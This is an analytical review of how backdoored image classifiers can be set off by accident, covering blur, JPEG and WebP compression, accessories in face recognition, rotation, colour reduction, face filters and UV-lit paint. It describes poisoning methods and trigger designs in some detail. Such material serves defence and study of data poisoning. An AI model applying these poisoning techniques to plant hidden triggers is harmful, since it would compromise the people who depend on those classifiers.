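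Liu and colleagues may not have used a circular mask. They state that a filter at the maximum radius leaves the picture unchanged, which is true of a square mask, but a circle of radius 16 would still cut the corners off a 32 by 32 grid. If their mask was square, resizing approximates it more closely than it would a circular one.

One would predict, then, that a CIFAR-10 network with a trigger radius of 12 gives the target class to many clean pictures that someone has shrunk to 24 pixels and enlarged again. This is an untested prediction, and there are several ways in which it could be wrong:

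- The milder cut-off of resizing may fall just outside the range of radii to which the backdoor responds, especially if the attacker has narrowed that range.
- Real software only approximates the ideal. In the comparison of resizing programs in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021), several libraries produced aliasing when they shrank a picture of concentric circles from 200 pixels to 40, because they did not adjust their smoothing to the amount of shrinking.
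- A sharp cut-off in frequency leaves faint ripples beside edges. If the network learned those ripples rather than the missing detail, a resizing method that produces weaker ripples might leave the backdoor dormant.

A picture can lack these frequencies without anyone shrinking it on purpose. If a program enlarges a thumbnail from 168 pixels wide to 224, a common input size for classifiers, the result lacks the same top quarter of the frequency range as the example. It is also unknown whether similar filters trigger low-pass backdoors in networks that take 224-pixel inputs, because the largest pictures in the experiment were 64 pixels wide.

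### The missing clean network

Liu and colleagues did not run the filtered images through a network without a backdoor, so some of the target-class labels might be ordinary misclassifications caused by the blur.

This seems a minor worry when the filtering is mild. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) describes an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on pictures filtered at radii of 4, 8, 12 and 16. At 12 and 16, the pictures still contained enough information to tell the classes apart, and test accuracy rose and fell with that information. An ordinary network should therefore classify many pictures correctly at a radius of 12, and it seems unlikely to put 97% of them into a single class that an attacker happened to choose.

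At radii of 4 and 8, the filter left little information for the same ResNet-50 to use. A clean network will make many mistakes on such images, and those mistakes could favour the target class by chance, so the lower part of the heat map is harder to interpret than the upper part. Errors also depend on the kind of blur. In *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks under High and Low Frequency Information* (2020), the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50 fell as the smoothing window widened.

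The narrowed networks partly substitute for the comparison. Given equally blurred images, they mostly did not predict the target class, so blur at those radii does not push every network towards that class. But unlike a typical clean network, they had been trained on correctly labelled blurry images.

All of these results come from one preprint, which used small images and did not test ordinary blur, denoising or resizing. The finding that nearby radii also set off the backdoor is plausible because it agrees with the JPEG results, but it needs replication before anyone relies on the width of the range.

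### Blur and resizing in later studies

No study published by October 2026 appears to have planted a low-pass backdoor and counted how many clean pictures the network assigned to the target class after blurring, denoising or resizing. Several studies have applied such operations to clean pictures in networks with other backdoors. They report accuracy, which limits how many pictures could have been wrongly assigned to the target class, because that number cannot exceed the total number misclassified.

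In their July 2026 experiments, Feng and colleagues found that resizing pictures changed clean accuracy little, so unintended activation could have affected only a few of them. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) applied 15 standard corruptions, including several kinds of blur, to clean pictures at five levels of severity. In networks with five different backdoors, accuracy declined along similar curves for most of the corruptions. If one corruption had often set off a backdoor, its curve should have fallen below the others, although a small effect might not be visible.

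The limit is much looser in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), which tests smoothing on six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. Smoothing cut their clean accuracy from 90.5–93.7% to 33.0–47.1%. After smoothing, the networks mislabeled more than half of the clean pictures, but the accuracy figures do not show which wrong labels they assigned.

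In four of the six networks, only 2.0% to 3.3% of triggered pictures were assigned to the target class after smoothing. If smoothing alone had set off those backdoors, it should have done so in these pictures too. In the other two networks, the ASR after smoothing was 88.0% and 70.1%. Their triggers, a low-frequency pattern and a set of stripes, can both survive smoothing, so the high rates do not show that smoothing would affect a clean picture. Blurring suppresses fine-patterned triggers. In *Checkerboard* (2026), averaging over windows of 5 by 5 pixels reduced the ASR of a pixel-by-pixel chequered trigger on CIFAR-10 to about 1%.

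The closest later work, *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026), compared ten ways of altering a picture and then partly undoing the change. One method halved the picture's size and enlarged it again, which by the reasoning above corresponds to a radius of 8 on CIFAR-10. Others blurred and then sharpened the picture, or added noise and then removed it. *Lite-BD* tested all ten on 100 clean pictures and their triggered versions, with five types of backdoor. Halving and enlarging reduced the ASR the most on average. None of the five triggers was a low-pass filter, so the comparison provides little evidence about triggers that consist of missing detail.

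In their larger comparison, they tested an older defence, which shrinks a picture and fills the freed space with a border, on ten backdoored networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Clean accuracy fell to 28.1% on average. It was lowest, at 7.0%, for the network whose trigger reduces the number of brightness levels in the picture, and next lowest, at 17.5%, for the network whose trigger warps the picture. These are the two networks in the comparison whose triggers transform the whole picture rather than add a pattern.

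Shrinking may have set off both backdoors in clean pictures. It is equally possible that these two networks are unusually inaccurate on pictures with borders. Miah and Bi report the accuracy on clean pictures but not the share that the networks assigned to the target class, and they include no clean network for comparison, so their figures fit either explanation.

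## Lossy compression that sets off a backdoor

People save photographs as JPEGs far more often than they deliberately smooth them. JPEG compression is lossy, meaning that it permanently discards some detail. *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression* (Duan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor intended to respond to JPEG compression at any quality setting. In the paper's opening illustration, a clean network still recognises a stop sign after JPEG compression, but the backdoored network labels it "left turn".

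### Training the tables along with the network

The attacker here controls the whole training process and hands over a finished network. The obvious method is to save some training pictures at a fixed quality and give them the target label. Duan and colleagues tried this on German traffic signs with the standard quantisation tables for quality 90. The attack success rate was 99.99% on pictures compressed with those tables, and clean accuracy was 99.27%. However, the backdoor worked much less reliably at other quality settings. The researchers concluded that the network had learned the traces of that pair of tables instead of compression in general.

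One pair of quantization tables could leave its own traces because, after decoding, every coefficient is close to a multiple of its table entry. A coefficient of 20 becomes 21 if the entry is 3, and 16 if the entry is 16. A network trained only on images with an entry of 3 in that position could learn to detect multiples of 3, which is useless at other compression settings.

Their solution was to let training adjust the tables as well as the network's weights. With B(x) for the picture after compression with the current tables, training tries to minimise

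L = ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(B(x)), t)

where ℓ is a penalty for giving the wrong label. The first term rewards correct labels on uncompressed pictures, and the second rewards the target class on compressed ones.

Rounding makes this difficult. Training depends on calculating how the penalty would change if a number changed slightly, but a slight change to a table entry usually leaves the rounded coefficient unchanged. So they replaced the rounding step with a smooth curve that closely approximates it. Each update could then raise or lower the table entries to reduce the penalty, within limits of 2 and 15.

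The paper doesn't explain why this produces a broader response. A likely reason is that the tables keep changing during training, so only a rule based on what they have in common stays useful.

### Ordinary JPEG files

The backdoor cost little clean accuracy and worked almost perfectly on pictures compressed with the learned tables.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Clean accuracy with backdoor | ASR with learned tables |
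| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.67% | 99.40% | 99.95% |
| German traffic signs | 99.52% | 99.48% | 99.98% |
| CelebA | 79.14% | 78.60% | 100.00% |

Duan and colleagues then ran a test that matters more for innocent users, compressing clean test pictures with standard JPEG at qualities from 90 down to 10. On all three datasets, the attack success rate was above 97.5% at quality 90 and above 99% at every other quality they tested.

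JPEG quality settings of 90 and 10 produce very different levels of compression. In the common free JPEG library, quantization table entries run from 2 to 24 at quality 90, while the smallest entry at quality 10 is 50. The network had trained on entries no larger than 15, yet it still responded to far harsher compression. Ordinary errors can't explain rates this high on three unrelated datasets.

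The limits on the table entries mattered a great deal. The next table gives results for German traffic signs, averaged over qualities from 90 to 10. The last column is for pictures that the attacker compressed with the learned tables before standard JPEG compressed them again.

| Smallest entry allowed | Largest entry allowed | ASR, clean pictures after JPEG | ASR, poisoned pictures after JPEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
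| 2 | 15 | 99.67% | 99.70% |
| 2 | 45 | 84.63% | 99.67% |
| 2 | 75 | 82.03% | 99.95% |
| 5 | 15 | 33.37% | 34.03% |
| 8 | 15 | 29.97% | 31.16% |
| 11 | 15 | 23.53% | 23.67% |

Raising the upper limit made ordinary JPEG files somewhat less likely to activate the backdoor. This would fit the threshold model if larger entries raised the threshold above the damage caused by mild compression. Averages can't confirm that, since they don't show which JPEG quality settings activated the backdoor.

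The lower half of the table doesn't fit the threshold model. Compressing a poisoned picture again cut the ASR to about a third or less. If those networks had learned to respond to missing detail, the backdoor should have kept working, because a second compression removes even more detail. They must have learned something that a second compression destroys, perhaps the table-specific multiples described above. It is unclear why a smallest entry of 5 should be so much worse than 2. Duan and colleagues point to the narrower range, but going from 14 allowed values to 11 doesn't seem enough to explain a 66-point drop.

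Their conclusion about fixed tables also needs qualifying, because a fixed table doesn't always produce a narrow backdoor. The CIFAR-10 network that Lin and colleagues trained on a single fixed quality of 80 responded strongly to much lower qualities as well. Quality 90 may be a special case because it changes pictures so little. A network under strong pressure to tell such pictures apart has to rely on very fine traces, which are the most likely to differ between tables.

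### The problem of normal users

Duan and colleagues admit that normal users can set off their backdoor through everyday JPEG compression, and that this may expose it "before it gets deployed". A customer who tests the network on JPEG files would see it assign nearly all of them to one class.

One of their two remedies is to require a second, secret trigger, so that the backdoor responds only to a picture that carries this trigger and has then gone through JPEG compression. They report that this works. It would almost entirely end accidental activations, since a user would have to produce both conditions by chance, but victims would no longer set off the backdoor themselves, which is the attack's main attraction.

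The other remedy is to raise the upper limit on the table entries, which they say can keep accidental activation "within a reasonable range". This is hard to accept, because even at the highest limit they list, 82.03% of ordinary JPEG files still set off the backdoor, and any customer who looked at the results would notice.

### Poisoning with an ordinary "save as"

Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Can Attack*, assumed an attacker who doesn't control the training and can only alter the data, using an ordinary image program. They saved 5% of the training pictures as JPEGs at a default setting, equivalent to a quality of about 75, and relabelled them as class 0. The ASR was 99% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and CelebA. With 1% of the pictures poisoned, the ASR fell to 88% on MNIST and stayed at 99% or above on the others. On CIFAR-10, at a quality of 30,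 about 50 poisoned pictures out of 50,000 were enough for an ASR near 100%.

These results conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who found that JPEG compression at quality 50, a harsher setting, hardly worked as a trigger on traffic signs or handwritten digits. Differences in training might explain some of the gap. The order of operations might too, because the traffic-sign photographs vary in size and must be resized, and compressing before resizing leaves a different trace from compressing afterwards. Whether plain JPEG poisoning works on these two datasets will remain uncertain until someone tests both set-ups side by side.

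Yang and colleagues then tested whether a backdoor learned from one format also responds to another. They trained one set of networks with JPEG as the trigger and tested them on pictures in WebP, a format Google designed to make smaller files for websites. They then did the reverse.

| Dataset | Trained on JPEG, tested on WebP | Trained on WebP, tested on JPEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 43% | 100% |
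| CIFAR-10 | 41% | 92% |
| German traffic signs | 97% | 100% |
| CelebA | 42% | 86% |

Networks trained with WebP as the trigger responded to JPEG far more often than networks trained with JPEG responded to WebP. Yang and colleagues argue that because WebP leaves fainter artefacts, a network that learns to detect them is sensitive enough for JPEG's stronger artefacts to set it off easily. This agrees with what Lin and colleagues found about faint triggers. It also makes accidental activation more worrying, because WebP's changes are harder to see and the backdoor they plant responds to JPEG, the most common photograph format.

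### How much of the transfer is real

Some of these rates are probably too high. Yang and colleagues never state that they excluded test images that already belonged to the target class. If they counted them, even a model without a backdoor would have an ASR of about 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and much less on traffic signs, which have 43 classes.

CelebA's eight classes are uneven, so its floor could be much higher than CIFAR-10's. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) provides indirect evidence from tests of several older attacks after compression. One attack with a fine-grained trigger had practically stopped working on CIFAR-10, where it scored 11% to 13%, close to the floor. It still scored 27% to 31% on CelebA. The simplest explanation is that the target class makes up a little over a quarter of the CelebA test pictures.

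If R is the reported rate and b is the target class's share of the test set, and if the network labels all the pictures in that class correctly, the rate among the remaining pictures is

(R − b) / (1 − b)

For networks trained on JPEG and tested on WebP, this adjustment lowers the rate from 43% to about 37% on MNIST and from 41% to about 34% on CIFAR-10. On CelebA, where b is 28%, the rate falls from 42% to about 19%. For CelebA networks trained on WebP and tested on JPEG, it falls only from 86% to about 81%. The traffic-sign rates barely change.

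A variant of the attack avoids the problem by using a trigger that shifts every label to the next one in the list, so that class 3 becomes class 4. A picture that the network classifies correctly then never counts as a success. For networks trained on JPEG and tested on WebP, the success rates were 19% on MNIST, 26% on CIFAR-10, 65% on traffic signs and 2% on CelebA. For networks trained on WebP and tested on JPEG, they were 0%, 81%, 90% and 45%, in the same order.

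This variant is harder to learn. Even with JPEG in both training and testing, it reached only 76% on CelebA, so lower rates were to be expected, but 2% is very low. Taken with the correction above, it suggests that WebP rarely sets off a JPEG backdoor in a CelebA network. Yang and colleagues don't report how the MNIST network did on WebP itself, so the 0% there may mean only that the network never learned the WebP version of the backdoor.

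### Why WebP worked and JPEG2000 did not

Duan and colleagues also tried to activate their backdoor with JPEG2000, a later format that has little in common with JPEG. It failed, doing no better than colour reduction or added noise. They took this as proof that the network had learned JPEG compression specifically.

*Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes JPEG as based on the discrete cosine transform, JPEG2000 on a wavelet transform, and WebP on the VP8 video format. Like JPEG, VP8 cuts the picture into small blocks and applies a cosine transform, but it first predicts each block from its neighbours and encodes only the difference. Lossy WebP normally stores colour at half resolution, as JPEG usually does. A wavelet transform instead splits a large area, often the entire picture, into coarse and fine layers. A network that had learned to detect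 block edges or blurred colour could therefore respond to both JPEG and WebP but not to JPEG2000.

If that is right, it helps clarify whether JPEG backdoors respond to missing detail or to added artefacts. JPEG2000 also removes fine detail, so if missing detail had been enough to activate the backdoor in Duan's network, low-quality JPEG2000 should have activated it.

But the test may have been too weak to show this. The paper names no quality setting for JPEG2000, which has a lossless mode that changes no pixels. On each dataset, the paper reports the same rate for JPEG2000, colour reduction and noise. That rate looks like the baseline for the target class, which suggests that none of the three had any effect. Very mild or lossless compression would explain this for JPEG2000.

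The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Yang and colleagues didn't test JPEG2000 and Duan and colleagues didn't report WebP as an accidental trigger alongside it. Their backdoors also came about differently, one from tables that changed during training and the other from a fixed setting. To separate the effect of the kind of artefact from that of its strength, researchers would have to save clean pictures in all three formats at several settings, match the settings by how much they alter the pixels, and run the pictures through both types of network. If WebP set off a backdoor and JPEG2000 didn't at the same strength, the blocks or the colour would be the likely cause.

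### Photographs that were already JPEGs

The backdoor in Duan's network did not send every picture that had ever been a JPEG to the target class. CelebA's photographs come as JPEG files, so even the "clean" pictures had gone through JPEG before the experiment began. The network still classified 78.60% of them correctly, almost as many as a network without a backdoor.

The probable reason is that the images were shrunk after their original compression. Duan and colleagues followed the set-up in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), where the network receives CelebA faces at 64 by 64 pixels. The usual CelebA files are 178 pixels wide and 218 high. Shrinking them to 64 by 64 leaves each of JPEG's eight-pixel blocks less than three pixels across, and averaging neighbouring pixels blurs the remaining traces of compression. If the attacker then compresses the small image, the image gets a new grid of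 full eight-pixel blocks. The network therefore probably learned to distinguish recent compression at its own input size from earlier compression at a larger size.

The cue could also be a second round of compression. Yang and colleagues remark that an attacker can make a trigger by recompressing files that are already lossy, and if that happened at full size, the network would be responding to the double compression. In *Aligned and Non-Aligned Double JPEG Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Barni, Bondi and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise twice-compressed pictures and got good results even at 64 by 64 pixels. But they tested aligned and misaligned block grids, and a trace that survives a shifted grid won't necessarily survive shrinking.

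The risk therefore depends on whether a system compresses an image before or after shrinking it. A website that receives a large JPEG, decodes it and shrinks it for the classifier treats the picture much as the experimenters treated clean CelebA images. A website that makes small thumbnails, saves them as JPEGs and then classifies them does what the attacker did, so a photograph that is harmless on the first site could set off the backdoor on this one.

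Yang and colleagues showed that a backdoor can form even when every label is correct, if an attacker compresses only the pictures in the target class. A dataset builder can do the same by accident, by collecting one class as JPEGs and another in a lossless format. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found biases of this kind in datasets for detecting AI-generated images, and showed that detectors trained on one of them, GenImage, had learned from JPEG compression and picture size. Removing the biases made the detectors considerably more robust to JPEG compression.

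Compression can push pictures towards one label in a detector trained on badly mixed image formats. From outside, this would look much like a backdoor, but it isn't one because nobody hid the behaviour in the detector. It makes a clean network harder to use as a comparison, because a network without a backdoor may still respond to compression if its training formats were badly mixed.

The measured effect of compression can depend on how the images were previously saved. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector that seemed to improve when the researchers compressed GenImage pictures to quality 50. When they re-encoded every picture at quality 95 to make them comparable, half of the improvement disappeared. Most of the rest came from one generator's pictures.

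In 2026, Li and colleagues applied the same idea to the two compression backdoors. They passed both the poisoned and clean pictures through the same lossy compression, as might happen when someone stores and distributes a dataset. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell to 23.20% for Yang's attack and 27.10% for Duan's. On CelebA, it fell to 30.84% and 28.62%, roughly the minimum for that dataset. Compression no longer distinguished the poisoned pictures from the clean ones, so the network had little difference to learn.

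This helps anyone who trains on downloaded pictures and can compress them all the same way beforehand. It is less useful to a customer who buys a finished network, because in Duan's threat model the attacker runs the training and can leave the clean pictures uncompressed.

### A service that recompresses some uploads

Suppose cameras in delivery vans photograph traffic signs and send 20,000 pictures a day to a server that classifies them. Most arrive uncompressed, but when the connection is poor, the camera saves the picture as a JPEG at the classifier's input size. This happens to 15% of the pictures, or 3,000 a day. The classifier contains Duan's backdoor, and none of the pictures shows the target sign.

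The number of activations to expect is the number of pictures, times the share that the cameras compress, times the rate at which compressed pictures set off the backdoor. If the mix of quality settings resembles the one in the experiment, that gives

20,000 × 0.15 × 0.9967 ≈ 2,990

wrong answers a day, all naming the same sign. The other 17,000 pictures should produce about 88 ordinary errors, going by the network's clean accuracy of 99.48%. Overall accuracy drops to about 85%.

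A clean network would also misclassify some of the compressed pictures. Even if it got 3% of them wrong and labeled all of those as the target sign, that would be 90 pictures, leaving about 2,900 attributable to the backdoor. With the table limit raised to 75, the daily total would still be about 2,460.

Changing the format may not help. If the network instead had Yang's JPEG backdoor and the cameras switched to WebP, the 97% transfer rate for traffic signs would mean about 2,910 wrong answers a day. The 41% rate measured on CIFAR-10 would mean 1,230, before correcting for pictures that belong to the target class.

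The operator would quickly notice any of these numbers. But if the connection were almost always good and the cameras compressed only one picture in a thousand, Duan's backdoor would cause about 20 wrong answers a day among roughly 100 ordinary errors. Someone would have to sort the errors by label or file format to see anything strange.

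## Colour changes, rotation and everyday objects as accidental triggers

People can set off a backdoor by accident if they wear the attacker's trigger or something like it, as with the visitor in thick black glasses. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues measured how often this happens in face recognition.

### Twenty-six accessories

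Researchers photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, a strip of white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took networks that already recognised faces and retrained the last layers to identify the ten volunteers. A quarter of the training pictures showed people wearing one of the objects, all labelled as the same target person. They trained a separate network with each volunteer as the target. In one standard network design, the attack success rate, meaning the share of pictures with the object that the network labelled as the target, was 98% for the bandana and 100% for the sunglasses.

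To test for accidental triggers, the researchers took new photographs in which each volunteer wore one of 26 common accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands, hats and jewellery. An accessory's false positive rate is how often it activates the backdoor, causing the network to identify the wearer as the target person.

With the bandana backdoor, more than half of the 26 accessories had a false positive rate above 50%, and hats and headbands of several colours had very high rates. With the sunglasses backdoor, the same accessories averaged only 20%. Wenger and colleagues then tried 15 other pairs of sunglasses, and 14 of them never activated the backdoor.

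The paper gives no false positive rates for a clean network, but the number of targets, ten, lets us estimate an upper limit on the rate from ordinary errors. A clean network gives each picture one name, so each error can match only one of the nine possible wrong names. Averaged over all targets, ordinary errors can therefore produce a false positive rate of at most one in nine, or about 11%. If the reported rates are averages over the ten networks, as the paper's main results are, then ordinary errors alone can't explain the 20% rate for sunglasses, and rates above 50% must come mostly from the backdoor.

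The paper's ASR figures seem to include pictures of the target person, since networks without a backdoor score 10%. The false positive rates probably exclude them, because the rates for 14 pairs of sunglasses could hardly have been zero if every correct recognition of the target had counted as an activation.

### Three people with glasses

Scarves and hats activated a sunglasses backdoor more than other sunglasses did. Wenger and colleagues traced this to the clean training pictures, in which three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses. Because those pictures were correctly labelled, training penalised the network for treating eyewear in general as the trigger.

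They removed the three people and trained new networks on the other seven.

| | With the three glasses wearers | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 other pairs of sunglasses | 14 pairs at 0% | All 15 pairs at 100% |
| 26 other accessories, average | 20% | Above 50% |

Plain errors don't explain the change, because with seven people they could produce a rate of at most one in six, or 17%. The researchers ran no control that removed three people without glasses, so part of the rise could come from having less training data or fewer names to choose from. That seems unlikely to account for a jump from zero to 100%.

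Clean training data narrows a backdoor if it includes correctly labelled near-matches to the trigger. Liu and colleagues included such examples on purpose when they added pictures filtered at neighbouring radii. Here it happened by chance, because some of the volunteers wore glasses. Their ordinary eyeglasses also made the network less responsive to hats and scarves. Perhaps the network treated anything unusual on the head as the trigger until that rule produced errors on the glasses wearers during training.

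A false positive rate measured on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the same trigger's rate on another. A sunglasses trigger that is narrow in a dataset with glasses wearers becomes very broad in one without them. If a company collects only portraits of people with bare heads and faces, a backdoor can easily respond to ordinary clothing.

An attacker can also supply the near-matches. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in five other bandanas and added these pictures, correctly labelled, to the poisoned training set. This greatly reduced the false positives among the 26 accessories but did not eliminate them. It also makes the backdoor harder to notice for the network's owner, who might have become suspicious if the network kept identifying people in hats as the same colleague.

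A backdoor can also respond to plain faces when its trigger is hard to learn, as happened with the earrings. Face recognition networks rely mostly on the middle of the face, so they learned this trigger badly. Accuracy on faces without the trigger fell from 99–100% to between 63% and 92%, depending on the network design, and the networks tended to misidentify people as the target. Wenger and colleagues think the networks had associated some facial features in the poisoned pictures with the target, and then detected those features on people without earrings. When they used editing software to move the earring to the middle of the face, this accuracy recovered to 100% in one design.

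### Tilted pictures and tilted signs

Rotation is easier to study than clothing because an angle is a single number. In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) rotated some of the training pictures by 15, 30, 45 or 90 degrees and gave them the target label. A user could then accidentally trigger the backdoor by holding the camera crooked or uploading a photograph sideways. A traffic sign could also trigger it if a lorry had bent the post.

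They tested networks trained on German traffic signs with pictures rotated in five-degree steps through a full circle. This measures unintended activation directly, because the attacker did not choose most of those angles. The middle column below gives the range of angles at which the network assigned at least half of the pictures to the target class. The last column gives that range when every picture was also rotated at random during training by up to 45 degrees either way, a common technique for making networks less sensitive to tilt.

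| Trigger angle | Range without random rotation | Range with random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 25° to 45° | 65° to 80° |
| 90° | 75° to 110° | 60° to 135° |

The ranges without random rotation extend further above the trigger angle than below it. For a network with a 15-degree trigger, the most effective angle was actually 20 degrees. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose the tilts of clean pictures follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of σ, while the tilts of poisoned pictures follow the same curve centred on the trigger angle β. Let ρ be the poisoned share of the training set. The best possible classifier then prefers the target class at every tilt above

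β/2 + (σ²/β) · ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)

With a trigger of 30 degrees, 1% poisoning and a σ of 8 degrees (chosen only for illustration), the boundary is at about 25 degrees. In this model, a larger tilt is always stronger evidence of poisoning, up to 180 degrees. Real networks stop responding well before that, probably because their training data contains too few steeply tilted pictures for them to learn a response.

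Random rotation during training shifts the range of angles that activate the backdoor because it applies to the poisoned pictures too. With a 30-degree trigger, the poisoned pictures are rotated by −15 to 75 degrees and the clean ones by −45 to 45. Below 45 degrees, clean pictures far outnumber poisoned ones, so the network learns the correct labels there. Between 45 and 75 degrees, nearly every training picture is poisoned. With a 90-degree trigger, that zone runs from 45 to 135 degrees. Both zones are close to the measured ranges.

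The rotated clean pictures act as near-matches, much like the volunteers with glasses. In a network with a 30-degree trigger and 1% poisoning, they cut the ASR at 30 degrees from 79.5% to 0.6%, which protects people who hold a camera slightly crooked. But with a 90-degree trigger, the same technique more than doubled the range of angles that activated the backdoor, so a picture tilted by 65 degrees could now set it off. Rotating the training pictures through the full circle removed the response at every trigger angle, but this usually lowers clean accuracy, especially on signs where direction matters, such as "turn left" and "turn right".

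Wu and colleagues also tilted a real stop sign and took 30 photographs at each angle. With 1% poisoning, the networks classified the stop sign as the attacker's target sign in 14% of the photographs at 15 degrees, 64% at 30 degrees and 93% at 45 degrees. Each network was tested at the angle used in its training, so these results measure the attacker's intended trigger, but a sign on a bent post would look the same in a photograph. The digital results are less certain to apply to pictures rotated in editing software, because many programs fill the corners with black triangles, which Wu and colleagues avoided by cropping each picture from a larger one.

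### Bottles that a detector overlooks

The traffic-sign results include no comparison with a clean network, but another experiment in the same study does. It used an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. Wu and colleagues pasted tilted bottles into 1% of the training pictures without marking them as objects, so the detector learned to ignore tilted bottles. The attack succeeds when the detector misses the bottle, so it has no target class.

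A clean detector missed 14.3% of upright bottles. The table shows how often each detector missed bottles after the attack.

| Trigger angle | Upright bottles, backdoored | Tilted bottles, clean | Tilted bottles, backdoored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 32.4% | 36.4% | 84.5% |
| 30° | 14.8% | 49.1% | 92.0% |
| 45° | 15.4% | 59.3% | 92.1% |
| 90° | 14.1% | 79.7% | 94.9% |

The backdoor raised the detector's miss rate by 48 percentage points at 15 degrees, but by only about 15 points at 90 degrees, where the clean detector already missed four bottles in five. Looking only at the backdoored detector would therefore make the larger tilt seem the more harmful accident, even though most of the failures at that angle would have happened without the backdoor.

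The detector with a 15-degree trigger also missed more than twice as many upright bottles as the clean one. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between a slight tilt and none. A bottle standing normally on a table was enough to set off the backdoor. Average precision, the usual overall score for detectors, did not reflect this problem. It stayed at about 89% because it was calculated from the ordinary test photographs, whereas the researchers had pasted in the upright bottles that the detector missed.

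### Fewer colours

The studies of colour depth, filters and facial expressions report the attack success rate only for the exact change the attacker chose as the trigger. Someone who makes the same change by accident can therefore also activate the backdoor, but none of the studies measured how similar a change has to be to do so.

Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, used reduced colour depth. A digital photograph normally has 8 bits, or 256 possible values, for each of red, green and blue. Their trigger leaves 5 bits, or 32 values. It replaces each value x with

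255 · round(31x/255) / 31

and rounds the result, so 100 becomes 99 and 104 becomes 107. The program then uses dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours and so prevents visible bands of colour. The ASR was between 99.79% and 99.99% on the handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and faces that the earlier compression studies used. Forty people who tried to pick out the altered traffic signs were wrong about half the time, so a user whose software does this to a picture would have no reason to notice.

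To set off the backdoor for certain, a user would need software that reduces every channel to 5 bits and dithers as the trigger does. Some embedded cameras and displays do something similar, using 5 bits for red and blue and 6 for green, but often without dithering. Saving a photograph as a GIF is a much more common way to lose colours, but it resembles the trigger less. A GIF image holds at most 256 colours, usually chosen to suit the picture, while the trigger allows 32,768 (32 × 32 × 32).

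Wang and colleagues also trained networks with other colour depths. The attack worked with 6 bits or fewer and weakened at 7, where the change is tiny. But they tested each network only at its own depth, so the results don't show whether a 5-bit backdoor responds to 4 bits or to a GIF. Their training method might make the backdoor respond to a narrow range of changes, because it uses pictures with small, deliberately misleading changes as counterexamples. These teach the network to respond to the colour reduction and not to just any faint disturbance. However, Miah and Bi found that a network with a trigger of this general type did worst of ten on clean pictures after shrinking, which could indicate a broad response.

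### Photo filters and smiles

Wang and colleagues mention earlier attacks that used Instagram filters as triggers. Anyone who picks the same filter because it looks nice applies the trigger, but Wang and colleagues give no rate for such users. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) gives figures for filters from FaceApp, a phone app that can make a face look older or younger, or add makeup or a smile. The paper also used four natural facial expressions as triggers.

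Each filter backdoor made the network misidentify one chosen person as the target when their picture was filtered, so it could be triggered by accident only if that person posted a filtered portrait. The expression backdoors applied to everyone the network was trained to recognise, and any of these people could trigger one by smiling at the camera.

| Change to the face | Poisoning | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
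| Old-age filter | 15% | 85% |
| Young-age filter | 15% | 95% |
| Make-up filter | 15% | 68% |
| Smile filter | 15% | 89% |
| Natural smile | 50% | 90% |
| Arched eyebrows | 50% | 70% |
| Narrowed eyes | 50% | 60% |
| Slightly open mouth | 50% | 80% |

These rates are rough because the samples are small. The filter rates seem to be based on 19 or 20 pictures, and each expression rate comes from ten. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. One of the ten pictures probably showed the target person, whom a network without a backdoor would also name.

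The smiles are still closer to real accidents than most test pictures in this field. They come from CelebA photographs of celebrities who didn't know about the backdoor, and they count as an attack only because the experimenters used them as one.

Sarkar and colleagues describe a training set in which the clean pictures show expressionless faces. It therefore contains no correctly labelled smiles, the reverse of the case with the three glasses wearers. If the owner had added some, the smile would have worked much less well as a trigger, since it would have appeared with both the correct names and the target's. At an automated passport gate, the main setting they have in mind, someone would probably notice a backdoor like this within a day, unless travellers kept a neutral expression.

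It is unknown whether one filter can trigger a backdoor trained on another, or whether a grin can trigger one trained on a slightly open mouth. Sarkar and colleagues ask whether FaceApp's artificial smile and a natural smile are interchangeable as triggers, but leave the question to later work.

### Light on a painted sign

More recent work makes the lighting part of the trigger. In *FRBAT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) painted traffic signs with an ink that is invisible in normal light and glows green under an ultraviolet lamp. In their demonstration, the network read the painted sign correctly until the lamp came on. In outdoor tests, the lit trigger worked in at least 90% of daytime trials up to two metres away, and beyond that the pattern was no longer clearly visible. At night the pattern was still visible at four metres, though the success rate fell to 50% at one viewing angle.

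Ordinary light therefore seems unlikely to activate this backdoor, even on a sign the attacker has already painted. An accidental green mark is a more realistic worry. The poisoned training pictures contained green patches with random four-sided shapes, so the network could not rely on a particular shape. It may have learned to respond to green patches in general, in which case a splash of green paint or a leaf stuck to the sign might activate the backdoor.

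Wu, Liu and colleagues did not test such marks, but their networks correctly classified an average of 96.4% of clean German traffic signs, so any greenery in those photographs rarely set off the backdoor.

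## Unintended activation in language and code models

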